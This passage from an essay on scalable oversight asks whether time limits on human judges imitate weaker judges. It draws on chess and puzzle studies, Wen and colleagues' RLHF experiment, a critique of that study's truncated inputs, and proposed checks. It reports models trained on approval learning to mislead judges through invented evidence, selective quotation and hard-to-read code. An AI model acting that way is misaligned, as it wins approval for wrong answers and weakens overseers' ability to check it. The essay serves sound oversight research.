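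The limit changed how people worked even though almost nobody reached it, which complicates the idea of a binding limit. The results also show one difference between time pressure and lower ability. Without a limit, the most able students spent much longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With 10 minutes, they mostly stopped doing so. Pressure therefore made them use their time more like weaker students, but they remained more accurate than those students, and accuracy fell by about the same amount for students of all abilities.

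*Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* warns that shorter time limits barely reduce a reasoning test's reliability but may greatly change what it measures. They can give more weight to attention and short-term memory, and less to looking for counterexamples and verifying solutions. Overseers need those last two skills to check AI answers, so checking seems especially vulnerable to short time limits, though the lesson from puzzles may not carry over directly.

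### Skill and time in chess

Chess is useful for separating haste from ability because players have numerical ratings and a clock, and computers can identify their mistakes. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

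In online games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate was nearly flat while players had more than about 10 seconds left, then rose sharply as the clock approached zero. Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players. The able judge in the example above benefits from time in the same way, so a tight limit may narrow the difference between strong and weak judges.

The difficulty of the position affected the blunder rate more than skill or time did. Increasing the share of legal moves that were blunders by 0.2 raised the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a very large difference in skill. An experimenter who gives one group of judges harder questions could easily mistake the effect of the questions for an effect of the time limit.

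A player's rating does not fully predict the mistakes they make in a hurry. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two versions of a model to imitate human moves. Both received the players' ratings, but only one received clock information. The researchers then tested both versions on positions in which the player had less than 5 percent of their starting time left.

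| Player or model, on the same positions | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People short of time | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |
| Model with a false clock showing plenty of time | 9.0% |

The model without the clock played too well because it had learned average behavior from both relaxed and hurried players. That result does not show that a hurried strong player makes different mistakes from a relaxed weak one. To test that, researchers could lower the rating they give this model until its blunder rate reaches 11.6 percent, then check whether it chooses the same bad moves as the hurried players.

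### Training a model to win approval in three minutes

The objection matters most for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used judges under a time limit to measure whether training on human-like approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

The models either answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model. One earned rewards from a model that imitated the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges, and the other from a model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies.

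For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

New judges then assessed answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the story on screen. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped recruits who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model.

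| What the reward imitated | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story judges' verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Simple program tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models were barely more often correct. Depending on the setup, 71 to 90 percent of judges made more errors after the training, so the results did not come from a few gullible people.

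Lower effort by the judges does not explain the rise in errors either. The readers used all three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

But the same figures show that time was short. The readers used all of their time, and the programmers used about 93 percent of their ten minutes when judging the trained model's programs. The study had no untimed group, so it cannot show whether the effect would persist if judges had more time. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare more and less capable judges.

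Judges who ran out of time and guessed would be wrong about half the time, but in the first setup the judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which suggests that the arguments misled them. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively, and contradicted itself less often. More time would probably help with invented quotations, because a judge can search the story for them. It might help less with an argument that quotes the story accurately but misstates what caused what.

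In programming, the judges' choice of tests seems to have been a bigger problem than the number they ran. One faulty program passed all four tests a judge wrote, and the judge became certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set. If the judge's tests had been a random sample from that set, the chance of passing all four would have been about 0.268^4, or 0.5 percent, so they must have been unusually easy. Another ten minutes of similar tests might not have exposed the fault, although a longer session could have given the judge time to think of harder ones.

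### What the trained model could see

The most serious criticism is that the reward models used in training for the story task never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this by examining the code, and report it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the software cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to defend whichever answer it gives. In their own run of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter,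 A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50. When they hid and shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance, so access to the story made a large difference. But even then, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so one of the other changes must also have affected the original result.

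Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information because human reviewers do not see everything either. They pointed to Khan and colleagues' judges, who had not seen the stories. But those judges saw quotations that software had verified, and the reward models did not. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs as the question and answer options, with no story, but the paper describes the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, so a reader would hardly guess that the model had so little chance of being right.

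The critics did not repeat the human experiment or retrain the model that imitated story judges. They examined the programming setup only briefly, and found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard for judges to read. It is therefore still unknown how often people would accept wrong answers from a properly trained model, with or without a time limit.

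Hiding most of each story from the model also makes the lack of an untimed group of judges more important. A model that has seen only a tenth of a story often has to invent evidence, which a judge with the full text and enough time can discover. The three-minute limit may therefore have kept judges from catching the kind of deception that the training encouraged. A model that knew the whole story could mislead judges with genuine quotations, and extra time might do less to expose it.

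Two other results support a weaker version of the original claim. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction, with more than 80 percent of responses earning the top rating, but increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. Neither result shows how much a time limit contributed.

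### Checks that can separate the two

The easiest check is to record how long judges take and how often they reach the limit. If they often reach it, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, their scores probably depend on the time limit. If they seldom reach it, the limit may still make them hurry, as Gonthier's 20-minute limit did. The 90-second limit in Parrish and colleagues' experiment could also have made judges hurry, even though most of them stopped early. Gonthier suggests telling people that the limit is enough for 95 percent of participants to finish comfortably, if that is true. If accuracy rises after such a message, some of the original errors came from feeling hurried rather than from running out of time.

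Experimenters can learn more by also testing the same judges without a time limit, on different questions of similar difficulty. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* warns that time limits can interact with anything else that changes between groups, so pay, instructions and materials should stay the same. Paying by the hour is safer than paying per answer, which rewards haste even without a time limit.

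If untimed judges catch nearly all the errors that timed judges miss, the limit mostly made judges hasty. If they do no better, the judges lacked something other than time. For Wen and colleagues' second setup, suppose that untimed judges accepted 20 percent of wrong answers both before and after training. The whole 23.5-point rise in wrong answers accepted would then depend on the time limit. If they accepted 20 percent before and 43 percent after, nearly all of the rise would remain without the limit, even though untimed judges were more accurate overall than timed ones.

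Such a comparison needs a lot of data. With about 100 wrong answers in each of the four conditions, the difference between the timed and untimed effects would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. That sample would probably be large enough to detect that the 23.5-point effect disappeared without a time limit, but not that it shrank by half.

Testing at least three limits can show whether accuracy is still rising and roughly where it will stop. Three are necessary because the curve has three unknowns, the delay, the rate and the final level. If the limits are equally spaced and all longer than the delay, each gain in accuracy is a fixed fraction of the one before. The final level is then:

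final level = A3 + G2 × q / (1 − q)

A3 is accuracy above guessing at the longest limit, G1 and G2 are the gains from the first and second increases in time, and q is G2 / G1. The able judge in the earlier example would score 0.354 at five minutes, 0.569 at ten and 0.699 at fifteen. The gains are 0.215 and 0.130, so q is about 0.605, and the formula gives a final level of about 0.90. The weak judge's scores would be almost identical at all three limits.

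A steep rise means that haste causes many of the errors at the shortest limit. A flat line suggests weaker ability, but only if the longest limit leaves time for a thorough check. The pilots at 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced a nearly flat line, but none of them gave judges time to read the story. Chance also affects the estimate. With 200 two-option questions at each limit, each score above would have a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, about half the second gain.

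Researchers can also compare the timed judges' mistakes with those of less able judges who have plenty of time. If each group got 32 percent of questions wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same question about 10 percent of the time. The real overlap will usually be higher because some questions are hard for everyone, so researchers need a second group of less able judges to show how much overlap to expect. If the timed judges share as many mistakes with the less able judges as the two less able groups share with each other, the time limit imitates lower ability well on those questions. If they share fewer, the time limit is causing some mistakes that lower ability would not.

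It also helps to record what judges did before each mistake. More time would probably prevent mistakes by judges who never opened the relevant passage, but probably not by those who read it and misunderstood it. Confidence is another clue. Gonthier's students became less confident as pressure reduced their accuracy, while participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. If timed judges know they have not checked enough, an overseer could use their doubts to decide which answers need a second look. That would work less well with judges who don't realize what they have missed.

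The last check is to make the AI system more persuasive and compare how timed and untimed judges respond. If persuasion misleads only the timed judges, they are probably relying on the argument because they don't have time to check it. If it misleads both groups equally, more time does not protect them, and the experiment is closer to the problem of supervising a more capable system. If it misleads neither, the system may not be persuasive enough to test the judges, and their mistakes are more likely to come from missing evidence or difficult questions.
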